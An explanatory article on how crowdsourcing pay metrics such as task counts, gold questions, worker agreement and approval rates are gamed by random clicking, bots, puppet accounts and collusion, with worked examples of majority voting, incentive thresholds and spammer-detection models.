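# How pay metrics in crowdsourcing are gamed by spam, bots and collusion

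## How paid crowdsourcing works and what workers are paid for

Paid crowdsourcing means dividing a large job into small tasks and paying many people, usually strangers working online, to do them. Companies use it to label the images and texts that AI models learn from, and to rate what chatbots write. Researchers use it to run surveys and experiments. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li et al., 2022) describes three parties: a requester, who posts tasks and pays for the answers; workers, who answer them; and a platform, which connects the two and controls quality.

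Requesters want information, for instance which bird a photograph shows. Information is hard to count, so they pay for things they can count, such as tasks finished, hours logged or test questions passed. A pay metric is any countable quantity that a worker's pay or access to work depends on. Gaming a pay metric means raising it without supplying the information the requester wants. For example, a worker can game the count of finished tasks by clicking through a thousand bird photographs without looking at them, or by having a program do the clicking.

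### One task, from posting to payment

Suppose a requester wants a model that can tell an owl from a falcon. AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* works through such a job with 302 photographs of birds. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Ground Truth is its data-labelling service.)

The requester first writes instructions covering which names workers may choose from and what to do if a picture is blurred or shows two birds. The work is then split into tasks. In Ground Truth, each picture is one task, and the software sends tasks out in batches (AWS, *Enhanced Data Labeling*). Some other markets use larger tasks. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compares task lengths across markets. Tasks take a few seconds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known open market for such work, and minutes to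 hours on Prolific, which recruits people for research studies. Projects on the freelance site Upwork take days or weeks.

Several workers see the same picture and each picks a name. By default, Ground Truth assigns three workers to classify an image and five to draw a box around an object, according to AWS's *Annotation consolidation*. Software then merges their answers into one label. If two workers answer "owl" and one answers "falcon", a majority vote gives "owl", with a confidence of two thirds.

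Before accepting the batch, the requester checks it for problems. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects and found three ways of checking: reading a sample, computing how often workers agreed, and comparing answers with "gold labels", which are trusted answers, often from experts, for a small part of the data. Payment comes after the requester's review. On Mechanical Turk, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which it counted as approved by default, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

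During training, the model guesses a name for each picture, and the training program adjusts the model to make the purchased label a more likely guess next time. The program doesn't check whether the label matches the bird, so a wrong label also changes the model, but in the wrong direction. The requester's payment is meant to buy training signal, which is the information in a dataset that lets a model learn what the requester wants it to learn.

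### Why requesters buy the same answer several times

According to *Consensus-based annotation*, part of the guide to the labelling tool CVAT, collecting three or five answers per picture costs about three or five times as much as collecting one, which is too expensive for some requesters. With the extra answers, mistakes can cancel out.

If three workers each choose between two possible answers for a picture, and each is right with probability *p* = 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.896. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right, *p*³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are, 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.384. With five such workers, the probability rises to 0.942. Two workers are no more accurate than one, because the vote matches the first worker's answer when they agree and is decided at random when they disagree. In AWS's bird data, a vote of two did about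 as well as a single worker. In the full run that AWS reports, majority voting identified 272 of the 302 birds correctly.

The calculation shows a gain from voting only if workers are right more often than wrong. At *p* = 0.4, a vote of three lowers accuracy to 0.352. The calculation also assumes that workers' errors are independent, meaning that for any given picture, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Without independence, multiplying *p* by itself is unjustified, and the gain from voting can vanish.

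Suppose one person controls two of the three accounts and enters the same answer in both. That answer wins every vote, whatever the third worker does. If the person judges the pictures with the usual skill, accuracy drops from 0.896 back to 0.8, and the requester has paid for three opinions but used only one. All three accounts now agree on 68 percent of the pictures instead of 52 percent, so the data look better. If the person clicks at random, accuracy falls to 0.5, even if the third worker is honest. Two workers who run the same program or agree on their answers in advance can have the same effect.

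Honest workers' errors are not always independent either, and voting cannot correct an error that most workers share. Harvey and colleagues point out that people may agree because they all misread the concept or an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The pictures that AWS's methods still got wrong were among the hardest in the set, and workers often mistook parrots, sparrows and canaries for one another.

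Some requesters go further and weight votes by skill. Suppose the two workers who answered "owl" are each right 60 percent of the time and the one who answered "falcon" is right 80 percent of the time. If the two birds were equally likely to begin with, the probability of an owl is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36,

so the lone falcon vote should win. In practice nobody hands the requester those percentages. AWS's software estimates them in a loop: it guesses the labels, scores each worker against the guesses, reweights the votes and repeats until the numbers settle. On the birds this got 273 right against 272 for the plain vote, a trivial gain, though AWS reports bigger ones on some other datasets. The method also leans on independence at least as heavily as a plain vote does, since a worker gains weight by agreeing with many others.

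There is decent evidence that pooling works when the conditions hold. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Snow and colleagues, who found that pooled judgements from non-experts could match expert quality across several language tasks. The same survey notes that pooling assumes workers supply "diverse, independent human inputs". Labelling tools can partly protect that independence. On the medical-imaging platform described in RedBrick AI's *Consensus projects and multi-reader studies*, people label each item "in the blind" by default, which prevents copying inside the tool but doesn't stop workers from talking elsewhere.

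### Preference data and reward models

To have a chatbot's answers judged, the requester shows a worker a question and two answers from a model and asks which is better, because there is usually no short list of labels to choose from. Records of these choices are called preference data.

Developers use people's recorded choices between answers to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Under a common rule, if answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A few hundred thousand human choices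 can therefore influence millions of answers that no person reads, so the choices need to reflect real preferences.

Preference tasks are harder to check than bird labels because two careful people may prefer different answers. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for these tasks. A worker who often disagrees with the others may have unusual taste or may be answering without reading.

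More recently, workers have also been paid to write grading rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. A computer can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write these rubrics, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One worker in the report, under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred others in writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

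### The pay metrics

Paying only for correct answers is difficult because requesters don't have the true answer for every item. If they did, Harvey and colleagues note in a footnote, they would not need to buy any. Santy and colleagues also observe that, unlike quantity, quality is not easy to measure. Each metric below is a substitute for something the requester cannot observe at a reasonable price.

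- Tasks completed. This was the basis of Mechanical Turk, which advertised a ["pay-per-task model"](placeholder)

 on the Amazon Mechanical Turk home page. Each submission is meant to stand for one act of judgement. To find out whether anyone judged, the requester would have to pay someone else to look at the same item, which costs as much as the task did.
- Time logged. Hourly pay suits work that takes hours, such as writing rubrics, and the hours are meant to stand for effort. Katya had to install monitoring software before starting. Software of that kind can record activity on a computer, but attention leaves no such record.
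- Check questions passed. A check question is a task whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with the rest; the literature calls it a gold question. The score is meant to stand for accuracy on everything else. Trusted answers are expensive, so they typically cover a small part of a dataset, and CVAT gives 3 percent as an example. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that gold labels have to be representative, or they will systematically miss problems.
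- Agreement with other workers. Agreement pay rewards a worker for giving the same answer as somebody else, and the match is meant to stand for truth. It needs no answer key, only a second worker, which is why it is so cheap. Whether the shared answer is correct remains unknown.
- Approval rate. This is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted, and requesters use it to decide whom to let in. It is meant to stand for reliability, which a new requester has no time to test. But under Mechanical Turk's 30-day rule, an approval could also mean that nobody had checked.
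- Points or tokens. Some labelling games reward players for typing the same word as a partner who sees the same picture. The points are meant to stand for a fitting description, and the game's software has no other way to tell whether the word fits.

The approval rate can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the worker. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on Mechanical Turk for a living and later helped organise its workers, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems they faced. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated disagreement as worker error and refused to pay large numbers of people, although unclear instructions or unanswerable items were the more likely cause of disagreement on that scale.

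Jobs often combine these metrics. For example, a job may pay by the task but use a check score to decide who may continue. All of these metrics track good work reasonably well as long as nobody tries to raise the number itself.

### The industry in 2025 and 2026

Mechanical Turk, the most famous open microtask market, opened in 2005, once had more than 500,000 registered workers, and shut down on September 30, 2026. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that many of its tasks paid only a few cents, that AWS gave no specific reason for the closure, and that AI now does some of the simple data work the platform used to sell. Much of the research on gaming pay metrics comes from this kind of market, where pay was low, tasks were short and requesters rarely knew who was answering.

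Survey panels, which are pools of people who have signed up for studies, are still heavily used. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 53 percent had used Prolific and 47 percent Mechanical Turk. As in industry, they had used crowdsourcing to evaluate the output of models (58 percent) and to train models (38 percent), and 33 percent had run opinion surveys. Most respondents worked on language technology, so the shares would probably differ among psychologists.

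Spending has moved to contractor platforms that recruit professionals to train AI models. The best documented is Mercor. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) puts its network at more than five million experts and announces new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor says about 30,000 people work in a given week, 凤凰网 reports. That is under 1 percent of the network, but it is a better guide to the size of the workforce. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 茄子 (2026) puts Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, with about 91 percent coming from companies that build AI models, and reports that roughly two thirds of revenue goes to contractors.

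Advertised rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour to US residents and the worst-paying $24. High advertised rates do not make the work secure. Katya's first project was paused two days after she started and cancelled within about a week after that. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep.

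<!-- Editing note: the link target on "pay-per-task model" in the first pay-metric bullet is a slip; keep the quoted words and delete the link. -->

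## When a pay metric stops measuring the work

A pay metric can be a decent guide to the work until money depends on it. The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984; first published in 1975) drew general lessons from the troubled years after the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit in 1971. One of these lessons became known as Goodhart's law: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law is about real regularities, not flukes. These regularities hold, but they depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

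Suppose a requester notices that workers who have finished many tasks label birds more accurately than newcomers. That may be true as long as nobody gains from a high count. If the requester then reserves better-paid work for people with 1,000 finished tasks, some workers will rush through tasks to qualify, and the old correlation will no longer describe the people who get in.

### Four ways a metric can fail

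*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric can stop tracking a goal. In the paper's model, a "regulator" (here, the requester) cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts anything that scores above a threshold. The crowdsourcing examples below are illustrations.

- Regressional. The metric equals the goal plus noise, so a high score is partly luck. If 1,000 workers are each right on 80 percent of pictures and all of them answer ten check questions, about 107 will get all ten right. A requester who keeps only those 107 has workers who are still right 80 percent of the time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric.
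- Extremal. The metric tracks the goal in the ordinary range and stops doing so at the extremes. Someone who labels 300 pictures in an hour may be practised. Someone who labels 5,000 is not looking at them.
- Causal. The regulator's own action breaks the link. The plainest example in the paper is a teacher who changes students' grades, which moves the number and leaves the learning where it was. Mechanical Turk's default approval after 30 days did something similar to approval rates.
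- Adversarial. Another person, with different goals, breaks the link.

Gaming is the adversarial variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide further by where the conflict comes from. In "adversarial misalignment", the other person already wants something that conflicts with the regulator's goal. In a "cobra effect", the regulator's own incentive creates the conflict. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the reward adds the metric to the things the other person wants, and that person then looks for any way to move it, including ways the regulator never considered, such as clicking through bird photographs without looking.

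The remedy depends on why the metric fails. Asking 50 check questions instead of ten would nearly eliminate perfect scores by luck in the example above, but it would do much less against workers who had shared the answers.

### Why pay pulls effort towards the number

Kerr (1995) looks at the same problem from the payer's side in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article. Kerr's premise is that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often neglecting everything else.

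One of Kerr's cases is the claims division of an American insurance company. Nearly everyone there got a 4 percent annual raise. At most two outstanding people per section got 5 percent, and people whose negligence might have cost them their jobs elsewhere got 3 percent. Hard work therefore earned one extra percentage point, while three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the entire raise. The company hoped to encourage performance, but the scheme produced attendance instead. Its accuracy measure also shows how a check that catches only one kind of error gives workers a reason to make the other kind. The company counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much often kept quiet, so new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

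Kerr blames several things, including managers' preference for simple, quantifiable standards and their focus on the visible parts of a job. Both apply to pay metrics. Kerr also mentions an everyday fix, which is to promise the neighbour's boy five dollars for mowing the lawn, payable after an inspection. This is harder to do with crowdsourced work such as bird labels, because checking a label takes about as much work as making one, while a lawn can be inspected at a glance.

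Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several activities and whose burden depends on the total effort. Raising the pay for one activity then draws attention away from the others. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, piece rates can raise volume but lower quality.

Paying per picture can give workers a strong incentive to rush. At a hypothetical rate of 5 cents a picture, a worker who spends 20 seconds on each earns $9 an hour, and one who spends 4 seconds earns $45. If nobody checks the answers, doubling the rate widens the gap from $36 to $72 an hour.

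Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even when good measures of output exist. More generally, the harder it is to measure the rest of the job, the weaker the incentive on the measurable part should be. In discussing the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, they mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating.

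The argument explains why paying more per task can backfire, but a fixed wage only partly solves the problem when the workers are strangers on the internet. They no longer have a reason to hurry, but they still have no reason to look at the task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. This suits crowdsourcing better because requesters already divide the work into pieces.

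### What counts as gaming

A worker who raises a pay metric, or keeps it high, without supplying the information the requester wants is gaming it only if they do so knowingly and for the reward. Without that condition, the definition would include much ordinary bad work.

A worker who honestly mistakes a falcon for an owl has made an error, but the requester still got the judgement they paid for. A worker who misreads the instructions and names the tree instead of the bird has also made a real judgement, but about the wrong thing. Two careful people who prefer different chatbot answers have both supplied what the requester wanted. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that statistical methods often wrongly treat this kind of disagreement as error.

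Deliberate poisoning means submitting wrong answers to damage the data or the model. A poisoner might do this without pay, whereas someone who games a metric wants the money and doesn't care what the model learns. Better payment rules can therefore discourage gaming, but there is little reason to expect them to stop a poisoner. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, poisoning is adversarial misalignment and gaming is a cobra effect.

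Badly written check questions are a harder case. Suppose the answer key lists "owl" for a picture of a falcon. A careful worker who answers "falcon" fails the check and may lose the job, but has not gamed anything. A worker who sees the falcon, guesses that the key is wrong and answers "owl" to stay in the job has gamed the metric while paying full attention. Munir and colleagues describe a common version of this, in which workers in insecure jobs avoid financial penalties by giving the answer they think the requester wants. This fits the definition of gaming, though the requester's penalties cause it and the workers are hard to blame.

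Whether using a translation tool counts as gaming depends on what the requester is paying for. If a worker translates the instructions for a photo-labeling task and picks the right bird, the requester has lost nothing. But if the requester wants to know how a native speaker would phrase a complaint, translated text doesn't show that, and a worker who knowingly passes it off as native writing is gaming the task. Santy and colleagues similarly hold that using a language model is not bad in itself and that what matters is how the worker uses it. The requester usually sees only the text. *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues, 2023) documents a newer type of low-fluency work and its effects on survey results, but awkward English alone cannot show whether a worker read the question.

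### Five types of worker in one survey

*Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) shows how these cases mix in practice. The researchers surveyed 1,000 workers on CrowdFlower, a platform that passed tasks on to several other marketplaces. The 34 questions covered the workers' backgrounds and two tasks they had recently completed. Each worker was paid 20 cents regardless of their answers and had no time limit. The researchers left some of the platform's quality controls off to avoid suppressing ordinary behaviour.

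Of the 1,000 workers, 568 passed two simple attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can answer, and 432 failed at least one. Of those who passed, 335 gave perfect responses throughout. Five experts sorted the other 665 of the 1,000 workers into types by reading their answers, and they agreed closely (0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). They put 166 workers into two types. The last column of the table applies the definition of gaming above.

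| Type | What the worker did | How common | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish or pasted the same text into unrelated questions | Nearly 60% of the 432 who failed a check | Yes |
| Smart deceivers | Kept to the required format with irrelevant content, such as "one, two, three" as keywords | About 13% of the 665 | Yes |
| Rule breakers | Ignored part of an instruction, such as giving too few keywords | About 65% of the 233 who passed the checks with imperfect answers | Sometimes |
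| Ineligible workers | Took part without meeting the stated conditions | About 2.5% of the 665 | Sometimes |
| Gold standard preys | Gave valid answers but failed a check | Over 6% of the 665 | No |

The checks were a weak filter. Only 59 percent of the workers who passed had given perfect responses. Judging by the rounded shares, roughly half of the smart deceivers passed both checks. About 40 people failed despite giving usable answers. If they and the 335 perfect respondents were the honest workers, the checks wrongly flagged about one honest worker in ten.

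Many of the workers answered the first open-ended question acceptably but slipped later. Over 30 percent of this group gave their first unacceptable answer at the second open-ended question, and another 30 percent at the fourth. Unacceptable answers were also more common on questions that took more effort, such as those asking for a description of a past task instead of its title. Everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effects of fatigue and difficulty.

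"Malicious" is too strong a word for some of these workers. Someone who leaves out two keywords may be lazy or may have misread the task, and Gadiraju and colleagues concede that they cannot tell a worker's intentions from answers alone. They also expect the mix of behaviours to differ between kinds of task. The typology is more useful as a list of behaviours to plan for than as an estimate of how many workers cheat.

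### When honest work pays better

A short calculation shows when gaming pays. A batch has *n* tasks, each of which pays *w*. An honest worker spends time and attention worth *c* on each task, while a cheat spends none. A worker flagged as a cheat loses the pay for the batch and an account worth *V* in future earnings. The requester flags a cheat with probability *D* and, by mistake, an honest worker with probability *f*.

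On average, an honest worker ends up with

(1 − *f*)(*nw* + *V*) − *nc*,

and a cheat with

(1 − *D*)(*nw* + *V*).

Subtracting one from the other, honest work pays better when

(*D* − *f*)(*nw* + *V*) > *nc*.

Suppose a batch has 100 tasks, each paying 5 cents and requiring effort that costs the worker 4 cents. The batch pays $5, and doing it honestly costs $4. Let *D* be the share of cheats caught and *f* the share of honest workers wrongly flagged. If the worker's account is worth nothing, *D* − *f* must exceed 4/5, or 0.80, for honest work to pay better than cheating. A requester who wrongly flags 5 percent of honest workers would then have to catch more than 85 percent of cheats, which is hard to do with a few check questions. If the account is worth $20, *D* − *f* need only exceed 4/25, or 0.16.

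The smart deceivers in the CrowdFlower survey fall in between. With about half of them caught and a tenth of honest workers flagged, *D* − *f* would be around 0.4. An account would then have to be worth more than about $5 for honest work to be more profitable than cheating on this batch. In the actual survey, everyone got the 20 cents regardless, so deceivers risked none of it.

A valuable account deters cheating less as the batch grows, though. With 1,000 tasks and the same $20 account, the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.57. A valuable account also gives honest workers more to lose from a mistake. An honest worker who can skip the batch and keep the account gains from doing the tasks only if *f* is below 4 percent. With *f* at 5 percent and *D* at 15 percent, honest workers do better to skip the batch, while cheats still profit from it.

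Each form of gaming attacks a different part of the inequality.

- Random clicking avoids the whole effort cost *nc* and pays off when *D* is low, for instance because there are few check questions or they are easy to guess.
- Bots make the same saving on as many tasks as they can reach. If a bot passes the checks as often as an honest person does, *D* equals *f*, the left side is zero, and no wage or account value is high enough.
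- Puppet accounts lower *V*. A person with twenty accounts can lose one and carry on with the rest. If a replacement costs $2, then *V* is at most $2 for that person, and the threshold in the 100-task example goes back up to 0.57.
- Collusion can lower *D* and raise *f* together when the requester checks workers by their agreement. If two accounts out of three always match, a majority vote never flags them, and it flags the honest third worker at every disagreement. Once *D* is below *f*, raising the pay or the value of the account only widens the cheats' advantage.

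The formula leaves out the effort a smart deceiver puts into looking honest. If that effort amounts to *k* per task, the right side shrinks to *n*(*c* − *k*). The formula also leaves out the many people who do honest work even when cheating would pay better. Kerr grants that some employees care about doing their job well, but says the person paying is then "only a fortunate bystander".

### How the approval rate wore out

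On Mechanical Turk, much of an account's value came from its approval rate, which was once informative. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 33.9 percent of workers with approval rates below 90 percent failed at least one attention check, compared with 2.6 percent of workers above 95 percent. The 2021 study admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 percent, 1,000 or more approved tasks and Amazon's "Master" qualification, and 22.34 percent of them failed. The gap is large, although differences between the two studies make the comparison loose.

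Part of the problem was that high approval rates had become too easy to get. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared 15 combinations of approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 workers in most groups. Workers with approval rates below 99 percent did substantially worse work, so a filter set at 95 percent let in many of the weaker workers. Even among workers with approval rates of at least 99 percent and at least 1,000 approved tasks, only 60 of 92 in a follow-up scored 80 or better.

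*Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025) cites two studies from *Crowdsourcing quality concerns* (Dupuis, Renaud and Searle, 2022) that filtered workers by previous tasks and approval rate. Under a filter of 50 tasks and a 95 percent approval rate, 12.4 percent of 429 responses were usable. Under a filter of 1,000 tasks and 98 percent, 31.3 percent of 342 responses were usable, so more than two thirds were still unusable. Because these were separate studies, the filter may not account for the whole difference. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) required 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent, and its researchers still rejected 60.47 percent of their Mechanical Turk submissions.

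How far quality fell is disputed. Kay (2025) cites estimates ranging from 73.6 to 97.4 percent for the share of careless respondents on Mechanical Turk. The top figure comes from a 2022 study by Webb and Tangney, who judged only 14 of 529 participants valid. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* calls their central claims "radically misleading" and attributes the unusually poor result to how they collected their data. This criticism is a good reason not to treat the highest estimate as typical, but it does not show that the 95 percent filter works.

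Several of Goodhart's mechanisms probably contributed to the decline. If requesters reject only 4 percent of the work of someone who clicks at random, that worker's 96 percent approval rate passes a 95 percent filter. Weak checking therefore makes gaming profitable and also gives cheats good records. Wang and colleagues note that research rules require payment whatever the quality of the answers, which removes another reason to reject bad work. They also note that people use Facebook to trade accounts with good records. Wrongful rejections, meanwhile, could lower honest workers' approval rates.

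CloudResearch, which provides tools for recruiting Mechanical Turk workers, responded by vetting workers itself. According to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, some of whose authors work for a vendor, the company assessed about 165,000 workers and put about 65,000 of them on a blocked list. In a test with 900 participants, the workers CloudResearch had approved identified the content of images more accurately.

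## Random clicking and other answers given without looking

Random clicking means answering without looking at the task. It needs no software or accomplices, so it is the easiest form of gaming to start. How easy it is to catch depends on what the worker enters in place of a real answer.

### Four patterns

Suppose a requester asks workers "Is there an owl?" about each photograph in a large set, and one in ten of the photographs shows an owl. Workers can answer in several ways without looking.

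- Uniform random answers. The worker gives each option the same chance. With two options, about half the answers are right, however rare owls are.
- The same answer every time. The worker picks a button and stays with it. Someone who settles on "yes" is right 10 percent of the time.
- The commonest answer. The worker has noticed that most pictures show no owl and answers "no" to all or nearly all of them, which is right about 90 percent of the time.
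- Filler text. If the task has a text box, the worker types or pastes something to fill it.

Check questions catch most people who use the first two patterns. They often miss workers who always give the most common answer, because the correct answer to a check question is usually "no". Comparing workers' answers doesn't help much, since honest workers mostly answer "no" too. *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2011) describes the same trick in work for search engines, where people judge whether a web page is relevant to a query. Most pages aren't, so a worker who marks everything irrelevant is usually right. A long run of identical answers doesn't prove cheating, because owls are so rare here that a worker who labels 20 pictures perfectly will answer "no" to all of them about 12 percent of the time.

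Filler text gets through because an open question has no single right answer to check it against. *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2012) describes several kinds. A form can reject a blank box, and a program can detect the same sentence pasted into every box. Passages copied from the web, different each time and sometimes on topic, are very hard to detect automatically. A person could spot many of them, but the requester would have to pay someone to read every answer. Language models can now write such filler on demand.

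### Ten check questions and a pass mark of seven

Suppose the requester hides ten check questions in a batch and flags anyone who gets fewer than seven right. If a worker gets each question right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of passing is the sum of C(10, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 7 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. For someone who picks at random between two options, this is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 17 percent.

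The last column of the table gives *D* − *f*, the share of these cheats that the requester catches minus the share of honest workers wrongly flagged.

| Worker | Check questions | Passes | *D* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random answers | Two options | 17% | 0.78 |
| Uniform random answers | Four options | 0.35% | 0.95 |
| Always "no" | Drawn at random, 90% "no" | 99% | −0.04 |
| Always "no" | Five "yes" and five "no" | 0% | 0.95 |
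| Honest, right 85% of the time | Any of these | 95% | |

In the earlier example of a 100-task batch, with $5 of pay and $4 of effort, honest work pays better than cheating when (*D* − *f*)(5 + *V*) > 4, where *V* is the value of the worker's account in dollars. With four options, the checks deter uniform random answers even if the account is worthless. With two options, they do so only if the account is worth at least 14 cents. But if the account is worth more than $15, the 5 percent risk of a wrongful flag makes honest workers better off skipping the batch.

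The unbalanced checks favor a worker who always answers "no" over an honest worker. The first is right 90 percent of the time and the second only 85 percent, so the requester flags the honest worker more often, and better pay cannot fix that. Adding more checks of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the pass rate for always answering "no" rises to 99.8 percent.

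Balancing the checks solves this problem, because a constant answer then scores exactly five. A more careful cheat who answers "no" at random nine times in ten passes the unbalanced checks 91 percent of the time and the balanced ones 5 percent. The main drawback when owls are rare is that the requester has to find more owl pictures for the answer key.

Another option is to ask a question that anyone who looked could answer. In their 2012 experiments, Eickhoff and de Vries asked whether each web page was in a language other than English and put one known foreign-language page in every set of ten.

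### Finding spammers without an answer key

Requesters who have no check questions can compare workers' answers with one another. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model (1979), and AWS's software for weighting bird labels uses the same kind of iterative estimation. For a yes/no question such as whether there is an owl, the model gives each worker two accuracy figures. Sensitivity, α, is the probability that the worker answers "yes" when there is an owl, and specificity, β, is the probability that the worker answers "no" when there isn't one. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) sets out the steps.

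1. For each picture, start with the share of workers who answered "yes" as the probability that it shows an owl.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional labels and estimate each worker's α and β from them. A picture with a 70 percent chance of showing an owl counts as 0.7 of an owl picture and 0.3 of a picture without one. The average probability across all pictures gives *p*, the share that show owls.
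3. Recalculate the probability for each picture as *pA*/(*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*). Here *A* is the probability of getting exactly these answers from these workers if there is an owl, and *B* is the same probability if there isn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five workers are asked whether a picture shows an owl. Two careful workers, each with α and β of 0.85, answer "yes". The other three answer "no", as they do for every picture. A majority vote gives "no". In the model, the odds of an owl start at 1 to 9. Each careful "yes" multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The three "no" answers leave the odds unchanged, because those workers would have answered "no" either way. The final odds are about 3.6 to 1, a 78 percent chance of an owl.

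Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone whose answer doesn't depend on the true label, so that α = 1 − β. Their spammer score is (α + β − 1)², where 0 means the answers carry no information and 1 is perfect.

Uniform random answers have α = β = 0.5 and score 0. Always answering "no" gives α = 0 and β = 1, which also scores 0 despite its 90 percent accuracy. The honest worker scores 0.49. Someone who gets every answer wrong scores 1, which is sensible because a requester who knows this can reverse the answers. With more than two labels, the test is whether the worker gives the same mix of answers for owls, falcons and parrots.

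The plain model doesn't provide a cutoff for removing workers. Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, therefore starts with a bias towards classing each worker as a spammer, and adjusts the strength of that bias for each worker to fit the data. The bias weakens for workers whose answers are informative and strengthens for the others. Once it passes a threshold for a worker, the algorithm removes that worker and re-estimates the labels.

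In a simulation with five good workers, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM identified almost 90 percent of the spammers. The plain model, with a cutoff that Raykar and Yu call a heuristic, identified about 40 percent. Label accuracy improved less than spammer detection, and with many items the two methods were equally accurate.

These methods work poorly when one answer is rare or each worker labels few items. If a worker has labelled 100 pictures and ten show owls, the estimate of α depends on ten answers, or on about one if the worker has labelled only ten pictures. In the simulations, a majority vote seemed to beat both methods when one label was rare, and all three were about equally accurate when each worker had labelled only a few items.

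Like a plain vote, the model also relies on errors being independent. If several people alternate "yes" and "no" through the same pictures in the same order, their answers match perfectly, and the model can wrongly score their pattern as correct.

A low score doesn't prove that a worker is gaming the system, because Raykar and Yu's definition of a spammer also covers people who don't understand the labelling criteria. Requesters can justifiably leave out these workers' labels, but a misunderstanding is a poor reason to refuse to pay them.

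### Looking at the order of the answers

A worker's answers can look suspicious even without anyone else's for comparison. In *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024) look for three patterns: long runs of one answer, regular alternation and random guessing. For each worker, they estimate how often a "yes" follows a "yes", how often it follows a "no", and so on, then measure how closely these frequencies match each pattern.

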